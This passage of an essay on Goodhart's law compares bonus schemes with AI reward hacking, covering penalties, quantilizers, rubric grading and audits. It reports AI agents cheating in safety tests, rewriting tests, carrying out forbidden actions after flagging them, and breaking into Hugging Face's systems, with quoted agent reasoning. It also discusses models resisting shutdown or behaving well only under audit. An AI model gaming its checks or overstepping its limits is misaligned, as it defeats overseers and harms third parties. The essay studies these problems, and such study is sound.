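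Under this very strict definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of behaviours in the wrong order, even if training would never lead from one to the other. The theorem rules out a guarantee against harm for almost any useful proxy, but it does not show that harm is likely. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, four out of five proxies caused no drop.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical definition of reward hacking. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in the behaviour they usually see, so the definition requires a positive correlation between the two under some starting behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then achieves the goal less well than the starting behaviour did.

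In one simulation, a few self-driving cars tried to improve the flow of traffic among human drivers. The goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. The two go together when people drive normally, but cars trained on average speed learned to block the entrances to the motorway. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

This threshold is lower than the peak of the curve. In the table of replies above, the best of a million is worse than the best of 1,400 but still much better than a single reply, so it would not count as reward hacking. Under the invented formula, the result would not be worse than the starting model until a developer picked the best of about 200 billion replies. Developers can use Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold to judge whether training was worthwhile, but they need to know where the peak is to decide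 whether to train for another day.

### How often current models cheat

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work on chatbots and AI agents and attributes reward hacking to three forces. Developers compress complicated human values into a simple score, training strongly favours whatever raises that score, and models and their evaluators adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. Models may then pad their answers, invent reasoning for a guess, exploit a judge's biases or, at the extreme, rewrite the tests. The survey calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks".

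Measured rates of cheating vary widely between AI models. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of the company's own safety tests of AI agents. Across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

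All these developers train their models on imperfect scores, but that alone cannot explain why the models cheat at such different rates. In Gray Swan's tests, one of Google's models cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. Something that developers do must matter a great deal, though the figures do not show whether it is better scores, more careful checking or training against cheating. A low rate could also partly reflect cheating that is harder to see, as when Google accidentally penalised a Gemini model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning.

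Small differences early in training may grow into large ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) simulated training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. When 10 percent of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, training improved accuracy. At 30 percent, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. The more common accepted errors already are, the more strongly training reinforces them, so two developers with equally imperfect checkers could end up with very different models.

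Some cheating may still be inevitable, because even the best model's rate is not zero. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which every model tried to cheat at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. AISI, the British institute that ran the tests, did not prompt any model to cheat. It used another AI model to look for cheating, and AISI describes its counts as lower bounds because that monitor may miss some cases.

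AISI also warns that cheating could have worse consequences even if its rate stays the same, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that are more harmful and harder to detect. A rate of 0.8 percent would be excellent for a model that drafts letters, where someone can correct a bad one. At the same rate, an agent that carried out a thousand unsupervised tasks a day would cheat about eight times daily.

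### Stopping in time

The simplest way to limit optimisation pressure is to stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that requires knowing the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the goal. Under this rule, training ends when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain.

In the walking example, the goal is 45 degrees from the proxy, so the threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71. Along the wall, the walker gains only 0.38 kilometres towards the north-east for each kilometre walked, so under the rule the walker should stop on reaching the wall. If the goal were known to lie within 20 degrees of north-east, the threshold would be 0.34 and the walker should carry on, because following the wall would mean progress in every direction within that range.

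The rule prevented a drop in all of the paper's experiments, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the achievable reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is this large because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible goal would suffer. A walker who wanted to go due east, which is also 45 degrees from north-east, would gain 9.2 kilometres for every 10 along the wall, but the rule makes that walker stop too. The rule also gives no protection if the developer underestimates the angle. It is therefore best suited to cases where a drop would be very harmful.

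A developer who can measure the goal during training can stop when performance on it falls, instead of planning for the worst case. In the experiment that rewarded a language model for sounding like a lawyer, accuracy on held-out questions fell early in training, so the researchers could have stopped and gone back to an earlier copy of the model.

The training score gives no such warning. Moya and colleagues prove that if a checker accepts some wrong answers, nobody can detect this from the training record alone, even when the record is complete. The record contains the model's answers and the checker's verdicts, and it would be the same if all the accepted answers were right. Detecting the errors requires outside information, such as an audit of some answers against the true solutions.

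An experiment with a small language model shows how much audits can improve training. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules, but the checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and used the results to train the model away from its errors, 97.2 percent were correct. When they audited only a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2 percent were correct.

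The collapse is not surprising, because the researchers had planted the hint and taught the model to use it before training began. The success with a quarter of the audits is a more useful result, because audits are usually the expensive part. But the errors here were all of one kind, and a few audits are less likely to catch a model that goes wrong in many rare ways.

### Penalties and heavy tails

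Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the proxy score, and this penalty grows as the model diverges from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such a penalty can fail completely if the errors in the score have a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model writes a meaningless string once in 100 million replies, and the reward model mistakenly gives that string 10,000 points. A trained model that writes it once in 1,000 replies raises its average score by 10 points. Its other replies are unchanged, so users gain nothing. The divergence is only about 0.01, because it is an average over replies and few replies have changed. If scores followed a bell curve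 with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

More extreme errors take even less divergence to exploit. Suppose another string scores a million points and the starting model writes it once in a trillion replies. Writing it once in 100,000 replies also adds 10 points to the average, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. If the errors have a heavy enough tail, a model can therefore reach any average score with almost no penalty and be no more useful than before.

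The penalty works if the errors have a light tail and do not depend on the quality of the reply. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, relaxing the penalty raises the goal's value without limit, provided that value has no upper limit. The shape of the tail matters for the same reason as when a board picks the top scorers from a long list of candidates.

Kwa and colleagues tested two actual reward models, with reassuring results. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot replies roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for text that would score extremely high, but the best they found was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of replies would have required a divergence of 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Both reward models were small by current standards, and the researchers expect that later ones may have heavier tails. They also doubt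 that errors are independent of quality. A developer can remove the danger of a heavy tail by capping the score, since no string can then score 10,000 points.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead. It is the average ratio of the new probability to the old one, minus 1, rather than the average logarithm of that ratio, so it grows much faster when a model does something that used to be very rare. For both strings above, it is about 100. This penalty would also fail if the tail were heavier still.

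The new penalty comes with a proven guarantee that the goal improves by at least (*p* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))/*r*. Here *p* is the improvement in the proxy, *r* is the correlation between proxy and goal under the starting behaviour, and χ² is the divergence. Both improvements are measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the goal must rise by at least 0.63. With the same correlation and a divergence of 100, the proxy would have to rise by more than about 4.4 before the formula guaranteed any improvement in the goal.

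They also compare the situations a system ends up in, not just the actions it takes. If a simulated insulin pump gives slightly less insulin than usual at every step, each action is close to normal, but after many steps the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range.

The table shows the value of the goal in four of the simulations, where higher is better. The usual penalty is the KL divergence between individual actions.

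| Task | Starting behaviour | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual penalty | Proxy, best penalty tested | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not reported |

Training without a penalty worsened results on every task. The better penalties turned that loss into a gain. In the insulin task, they achieved most of what training on the goal itself would have achieved, but in the pandemic task only about a fifth. The table makes the penalties look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because it shows each one at the strength that worked best for the goal. A developer who cannot measure the goal cannot choose the strength this way.

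The chatbot has no figure in the last column because its "goal" was another reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a chatbot trained hard enough could exploit that model too. This is a reason for caution about every experiment that uses a gold model in place of people.

### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to maximising a score (announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things a competent person might do. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share *q* (*When to use quantilization*). A hiring board would do the same if it drew a name at random from the top tenth of its candidates instead of choosing the highest scorer.

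This limits the expected harm. Picking from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If actions in the base distribution do an average of $1,000 of damage that the proxy does not measure, the quantilizer's action does at most $10,000 on average, even if the most harmful actions all have the highest scores. In general, picking from the top fraction *q* makes the expected harm at most 1/*q* times the base average, as long as harm cannot be negative. There is no such limit for a system that takes the action with the highest score.

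A quantilizer is also safe from the trick that defeats the KL penalty. The model that exploited the 10,000-point string made it 100,000 times as common, whereas a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of replies could make it at most ten times as common, which would be once in 10 million replies.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. *When to use quantilization* argues that people may forget to include some failures in a reward, but should at least not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. If they leave those out, imitating them is not safe either. The risk also adds up over many decisions. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each time, a system that makes 1,000 independent decisions has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster.

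A quantilizer is limited to actions in the base distribution. One that picks from the top 1 percent of what ordinary managers do will act like a manager on an unusually good day, but will not find a strategy that no manager would think of. A smaller *q* gives better results but a weaker guarantee, and *Explained simply quantilizers* says the choice depends on how much risk one will accept.

### Does general-purpose AI need a limit?

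Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers should limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. No developer can write the full goal as a formula, and training never satisfies even the formula perfectly, so a gap always remains between the goal and the result of training. Whether further optimisation helps or harms depends on how likely extreme gaps are (how heavy the tail is), which nobody can measure without a formula for the goal. The gap can grow in many directions that the score ignores, so the three authors consider harm the plausible default.

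Some researchers think the harm from optimising a proxy could be irreversible. An AI system usually scores lower if someone restricts it or switches it off, so strong optimisation favours systems that resist control. Since nobody can find the point where optimisation becomes harmful in advance, they propose that developers stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or build models with too little capacity to reach that point.

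The step from an unknown tail to a probably heavy one is the weakest part of the argument. The score can ignore many things without the errors being extreme, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of a heavy tail in the two reward models they tested. The gap also varies greatly between scores. A program that checks formal proofs will rarely accept a wrong one, but flattery can easily raise a hurried user's rating. A single limit would be too strict for the proof checker, too loose for the rating, or both.

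Not knowing where the breaking point is gives a reason to limit optimisation, but it also makes it impossible to tell whether a given limit leaves a safety margin. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that even a crude objective can do better than no optimisation if the optimisation pressure is low enough. These results support a limit in principle, but they do not provide a way to find a suitable level of pressure, and the paper acknowledges that constraining a system also limits the value it can produce.

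Developers can sometimes find the turning point during training. Gao and colleagues predicted results far beyond their data, and held-out tests and audits can show that performance on the goal has begun to fall. If performance changes smoothly, training slightly past the peak does little harm, and the developer can return to an earlier copy of the model. Stopping well short of the peak would then give up improvements for almost no extra safety.

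This reply works only if the fall is gradual, visible and reversible. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the goal collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. A system that had learned to behave well only under audit would also pass the tests meant to reveal the turning point. A developer can reasonably keep optimising a chatbot's writing style until fresh human judgements stop improving. Maier and colleagues have the stronger argument for an agent with access to a power grid, because a blackout might be the first clear sign that optimisation had gone too far.

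## Judging by several metrics at once

When a single metric leads people to neglect everything else, an obvious remedy is to add more. A board can pay its chief executive for keeping staff as well as for profit, and an AI developer can grade a model's answers against a long list of criteria. Each new metric protects the part of the goal it measures, but not the parts that still have no metric.

Neth's example of a firm with two dimensions extends to three. Let *x* be profit, *y* the trust of the staff and *z* the products in development. The goal is *x* + *y* + *z*, resources limit the firm to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 24, and none can fall below zero. The best state has all three at 3, for a total of 9.

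Suppose the board rewards only profit. The executive lets trust and product development fall to zero, where each still uses one unit of resources (2⁰ = 1), and puts the other 22 units into profit. Profit reaches about 4.46, which is also the total. If the board rewards *x* + *y* instead, the executive divides 23 units equally between profit and trust. Each reaches about 3.52, for a total of 7.05. Adding the second metric recovers more than half of the loss, but product development still falls to zero.

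Adding a second metric can turn a harmful bonus scheme into a helpful one. A firm that starts with 2 each of profit, trust and new products has a total of 6. Paying for profit alone would leave it worse off, but paying for profit and trust would leave it better off. If the firm cannot survive without new products, however, neither scheme is acceptable.

A board can also use a second metric to measure the same thing. If interview scores have a correlation of 0.3 with ability, the highest scorer among 100 candidates has an expected ability 0.75 standard deviations above average. Averaging the scores of two interviewers with independent errors raises the correlation to about 0.41 and the highest scorer's expected ability to about 1.02 standard deviations above average. The board is then less likely to hire someone who was merely lucky. But if neither interviewer asks about honesty, the average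 won't measure it either.

### Weighted sums, worst scores and thresholds

Anyone who uses several metrics to decide on a bonus or a hire has to combine them first. The table shows the results of different rules for combining them in the example with three dimensions.

| What the executive maximises | Profit *x* | Trust *y* | Products *z* | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full goal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
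| *x* | 4.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 |
| *x* + *y* | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0 | 7.05 |
| 2*x* + *y* | 3.94 | 2.94 | 0 | 6.88 |
| The lower of *x* and *y* | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0 | 7.05 |
| *x*, with *y* at least 2 | 4.25 | 2 | 0 | 6.25 |
| *x*, with *y* and *z* at least 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| *x*, with *y* and *z* at least 3.5 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.46 |

A weighted sum lets a gain on one metric make up for a loss on another. Giving profit twice the weight it deserves does little harm here, because each further unit of profit takes more resources than the last. When the resources needed don't rise in this way, a small mistake in the weights can matter a great deal. For example, if an hour of work always adds one point to either metric and the bonus pays 1 percent more for a point of profit, the executive will spend every hour on profit.

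In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a deliberately flawed weighted sum. It combined an AI judge's score for quality with a bonus of 0.5 whenever a reply had some irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. The bonus was large, since a quality score above 0.5 counted as completing the task. In six of eight settings, the model learned to earn the bonus while quality levelled off or fell. On a test of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. In the other two settings, the model rarely produced the rewarded feature to begin with, and it may not have had time to learn that the feature earned the bonus.

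Judging an executive by the lowest of several scores prevents a high score on one metric from making up for a low score on another. An executive who scores 8 for profit and 4 for trust gains nothing by raising profit to 9. The rule suits a job in which every part is essential, but it rewards only work on the lowest metric, even if that metric is very expensive to raise or is low only because of a measurement error. The board also has to put the metrics on a common scale, by deciding how low trust must fall to be as bad as a given fall in profit.

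Minimum thresholds encourage people to do no more than meet them, as English ambulance services did with their eight-minute target. In the table, trust and products never rise above the level the board demands. A threshold of 2 for both gives a good result and a threshold of 3 would give the best possible one, but at 3.5 the executive has almost nothing left for profit, and at 3.6 no firm could comply. A board needs to know roughly what the firm can achieve in order to set good thresholds.

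Any rule the board chooses gives a single ranking of outcomes, and the board rewards the executive for moving up it. The combination is therefore itself one metric, and the argument about omitted dimensions applies to it. Product development continues only in the rows where the rule includes it.

### Grading a model against a rubric

AI developers use many metrics at once when they train a model on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. Another AI model, the grader, checks the answer against each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that comes from desirable criteria the answer meets and undesirable ones it avoids.

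Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 5 points for listing warning signs, 3 for advising when to see a doctor and 2 for not inventing a drug dose. An answer that lists the warning signs and invents no dose, but does not say when to see a doctor, earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such rewards hold up under training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. Each subject had one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the results but played no part in the training. Before training, the weak grader matched the panel's majority on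 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong grader matched it on 92 percent in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the grader newly credited. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | Science |
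|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the model's apparent new gains were false. The share of false gains may have risen partly because real progress slowed. When a model stops improving, errors make up more of its new credits even if the grader makes no more of them than before. But the answers also got worse. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors, the model lost about a fifth of its earlier improvement, while the model trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gains.

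The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required facts. In another 35 percent, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. A model trained for long enough can still exploit the fewer mistakes that a better grader makes.

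### Better grading can still reward worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether a higher rubric score meant a better answer. They had three judges compare the original medical model with the one trained with the strong grader. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The table gives their ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

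| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help to explain the result, because about 90 percent of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9 percent penalised errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong or tedious. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. In terms of the three-dimension example, the rubrics measured *x* and *y* in great detail and put almost no weight on *z*.

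The judges were less neutral than "without the rubric" suggests. They were instructed to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A patient who wanted a thorough answer might have rated the answers differently. On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and its answers improved by the doctors' criteria. The experiment would be more convincing if doctors or patients had compared whole answers. Even so, all three judges found the trained model less accurate and far more long-winded, and the wording of the instructions can't easily explain a fall of almost three points in conciseness.

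The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Under the weak grader, it peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop. But a developer could not have used it to find what the rubric left out. Under the strong grader, it kept rising until the end, even though the judges working without a rubric preferred the original model.

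### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random part of it at each training step. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and the reward for all 16 is based on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look well organised, then raises the reward only when that criterion is counted.

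The researchers trained models of three sizes and tested them on new questions with two judges, the cheap one used in training and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. With ordinary training on science questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 67.5 percent and fell to about 46 percent by step 600. When the reward ignored about half of the criteria at each step, the score peaked at 69.8 percent and fell to about 53 percent. Over the last 200 steps, it averaged 57.4 percent, compared with 50.4 percent for ordinary training. The gain on medical questions was smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1 percent.

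Hiding criteria therefore slows the decline but does not prevent it. A developer who stopped the ordinary science run at its peak would have a better model than one who hid criteria and trained to the end. The method is most useful to developers who cannot afford to run the stronger judge often enough to find the peak.

The researchers tentatively suggest that hiding criteria works by making narrow advantages less reliable. It does not change the criteria's relative weights on average. Suppose one answer leads the group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden, both answers lead by 5 points on average. But the first leads by either 10 points or nothing, while the second usually leads by between 3 and 7, so training rewards broadly better answers more consistently.

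Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in several criteria, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If three criteria all reward neat organisation and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together. They also tested giving more weight to whichever criteria best separated good answers from bad ones at that point in training. This did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on criteria the model was already learning to exploit.

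These scores still come from a judge working through a list of criteria. The experiment shows that hiding criteria makes a cheap grader harder to fool, but it doesn't show whether hiding them would have prevented the long-winded answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The reward cannot include a criterion that nobody wrote, however often the developer redraws the list.

### Ensembles and shared blind spots

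Before rubrics became common, researchers tried training a model on the scores of several reward models (an ensemble). *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) used ensembles to repeat Gao and colleagues' experiments. Taking the lowest of the several scores almost eliminated the fall in the gold score when the program picked the best of many replies, and reduced it in reinforcement learning.

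*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) found that using an ensemble of reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Some hacks worked on every model in the ensemble because the models had all learned similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members' training differed from the start than when it differed only in the last stage.

Adding interviewers helps less when their errors overlap. Suppose half of the variance in each interviewer's errors comes from something that affects them all, such as a candidate's famous former employer. Adding interviewers averages out the other half but not the shared half. A hundred of these interviewers would judge candidates slightly less accurately than two whose errors were independent. A second opinion is therefore most valuable when it comes from someone with different information, such as a former subordinate.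 Three AI judges from different companies are better than three copies of one, but they may still have learned the same preferences from much the same text.

### Training for the worst plausible goal

A developer can also use a single proxy and consider which goals it might stand for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from Laidlaw and colleagues' assumption that the proxy has a known correlation *r* with the goal under some starting behaviour. Many goals fit that description, so the method trains the system to do as well as possible under whichever of them gives its behaviour the lowest score.

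Suppose three goals fit the evidence equally well. One plan would score 10, 9 and 1 on them, and another would score 6, 6 and 5. The first plan has the higher average, but the method chooses the second because its worst score is 5 instead of 1.

Across all the plausible goals, the goal's worst-case improvement is *rp* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *p*²), where *p* is the proxy's improvement and χ² is the divergence, both measured as Laidlaw and colleagues measure them. With a correlation of 0.9 and with *p* and χ² both equal to 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.9, compared with 0.63 under Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. The new formula gives a larger guarantee wherever the old one is positive, but both become positive at the same point, when *p* exceeds √((1 − *r*²)χ²).

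In simulations that included traffic, a pandemic, insulin doses and a chatbot, the method did better in the worst case than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the actual goal. On the chatbot task, it also did better in the worst case than an ensemble of reward models. The ensemble brought only a limited improvement.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the assumed correlation, which nobody can measure without knowing the goal. Liu and colleagues tried several correlation values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The correlation also gives no information about situations that never arise under the starting behaviour. In theory, the worst case in those situations is unlimited, so the researchers left them out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how often they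 occurred.

A second version of the method assumes that the developer can list everything that matters and is unsure only of the weights. In the traffic task, the list might include travel time, acceleration and the distance between cars. This version, which trains for the worst case, coped best with unfavourable weights on the listed features, but lost its advantage when the researchers judged it on features missing from the list.

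### Balanced scorecards

Companies have judged managers by several metrics for decades. In 1992 Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed the balanced scorecard, which adds measures of customers, internal processes and learning to the financial ones. The scorecard is meant to keep managers from sacrificing the firm's future for this year's earnings. Paying managers on several measures also made surrogation less common in Choi, Hecht and Tayler's experiments.

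Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003), in a field study that Martin summarises on the Management and Accounting Web, examined a large financial services firm that scored its branch managers on a range of measures. The managers' superiors decided how much each measure counted towards the bonus, and put most of the weight on financial results. They also changed the criteria from one quarter to the next, ignored some measures that predicted later financial performance, and gave weight to others that did not.

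Many branch managers complained of favouritism and said they did not know what the firm was rewarding. The firm eventually replaced the scorecard and its broad set of metrics with a bonus formula based only on revenue.

A study of one firm cannot show how often scorecards fail, and superiors may have had good reasons for ignoring a measure that the researchers could not see. Judgement can correct for a bad metric, for example when a manager raises customer satisfaction by giving away services. A fixed formula would have kept the measures in balance, but managers would also have known exactly which one was easiest to raise. The study does show that putting several metrics on a scorecard does not ensure that they affect anyone's pay.

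Martin also summarises an article from the same year, in which Ittner and Larcker report that few companies had benefited much from measures such as customer loyalty and employee satisfaction. They blame companies for failing to identify, analyse and act on the right measures. A board that adds a staff survey to the bonus scheme should therefore first check whether branches with better survey results go on to perform better. It would have to keep checking after the survey became a target, as with a surrogate index.

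### Environmental and social targets in executive pay

Many large companies now also tie part of the chief executive's bonus to environmental, social and governance (ESG) metrics, such as carbon emissions or workplace safety. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, the legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) found that about half of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, used such metrics. They doubt that this benefits employees, customers or the public.

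One of their objections is that the metrics cover only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups. In the three-dimension example, adding a metric for trust could not harm product development, because the profit target had already driven product development to zero. Real executives look after some things that nobody pays them for. If the board starts paying them for workplace safety, executives may spend less time on staff training or on the firm's suppliers, and the people affected may be worse off overall.

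Bebchuk and Tallarita also found that outsiders could almost never tell whether the ESG targets were demanding. Suppose a chief executive receives $12 million in shares and a bonus of up to $3 million, a tenth of which depends on safety. The safety target is worth at most $300,000, less than the executive would lose if the shares fell by 3 percent. If the board sets an easy target and pays the money every year, the payment is in effect extra salary.

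Other researchers have found better results. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) report that firms reduced emissions, produced more green innovations and became more valuable after adopting social and environmental criteria in executive pay. Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) studied firms in many countries and found that ESG performance improved after firms adopted such criteria, although financial performance did not. Defenders of the practice can reasonably say that an imperfect metric for something important is better than none.

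However, firms choose when to adopt these metrics. A board that already plans to cut emissions may add an emissions target to the bonus to advertise the plan, in which case emissions might have fallen anyway. A fall in emissions also doesn't show whether suppliers or staff were neglected. The positive findings are good evidence against the claim that ESG pay only enriches executives, but weaker evidence against the claim that it diverts their effort.

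### Fewer metrics and narrower systems

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) wants developers to use simpler metrics that are harder to game, and to confine each system to a clearly defined domain such as legal work. This is almost the opposite of using a longer rubric. He argues that developers train a single general model on one imperfect metric after another, including user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He suspects that each round adds an ability but distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee.

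His main example is an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The agent had recognised the limit and crossed it to complete the task.

Acemoglu presents the wider distortion as a suspicion, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models that learned to collect the bonus did worse on the kind of task they had trained on than models trained without the bonus. Some of them did about as well as before on a general test, though the AI judge for that test may have given higher scores for the same tricks.

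The three-dimension example gives some support to narrower systems. Suppose the firm starts with 2 each of profit, trust and product development, and the board pays only for profit but prevents the executive from reducing the other two. The executive can then use only the firm's spare resources, which raises profit to 4 and the total to 8. An unrestricted executive who maximises both profit and trust reaches a total of only 7.05. Limiting what a system can damage may therefore help more than adding another metric, and the board does not have to know how much each protected dimension is worth.

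But limiting a model to a narrow domain does not protect the qualities its metric leaves out. The model that learned to sound like a lawyer worked only on legal questions, and its metric was very simple. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model also had a narrow job, yet its answers became longer and less accurate. Simplicity does not make a metric hard to game. Citation counts are simple but easy to game, and a program that checks formal proofs is hard to fool even though it is complicated.

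Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, objects that confining AI to safe domains would prevent experimentation and leave discovery to a few. People found many of today's uses by trying general models on tasks no developer had planned for. Gans would rather deal with problems as they appear, and he is optimistic because societies have learned to manage people despite their distortions.

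Societies manage people partly by restricting their access in advance, though. A bank, for example, limits which accounts a new employee can use. Gans has a strong case for letting people try a chatbot on any question they like, because the person who asks can usually reject a bad answer. His case is weaker for agents that can reach other people's computers, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

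## Judging indirectly

Every metric a board adds to a bonus scheme gives the chief executive another number to raise. Evaluators can avoid this by judging indirectly, which means learning about the goal from a number they don't reward. For example, a board might survey staff each year and use the answers only to check whether its bonus scheme is doing harm. The chief executive gains nothing by pressuring staff before the survey, so the answers should stay about as informative as they were at the start.

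For this to work, the board can't base the executive's pay on the survey. If it uses the survey to decide whether to keep the executive, the survey still becomes a target.

### Held-out measures and unannounced audits

A held-out measure is one that people record but never use to reward, train or select. The national reading test that revealed score inflation in Kentucky was a held-out measure, because schools there gained nothing by raising their scores on it.

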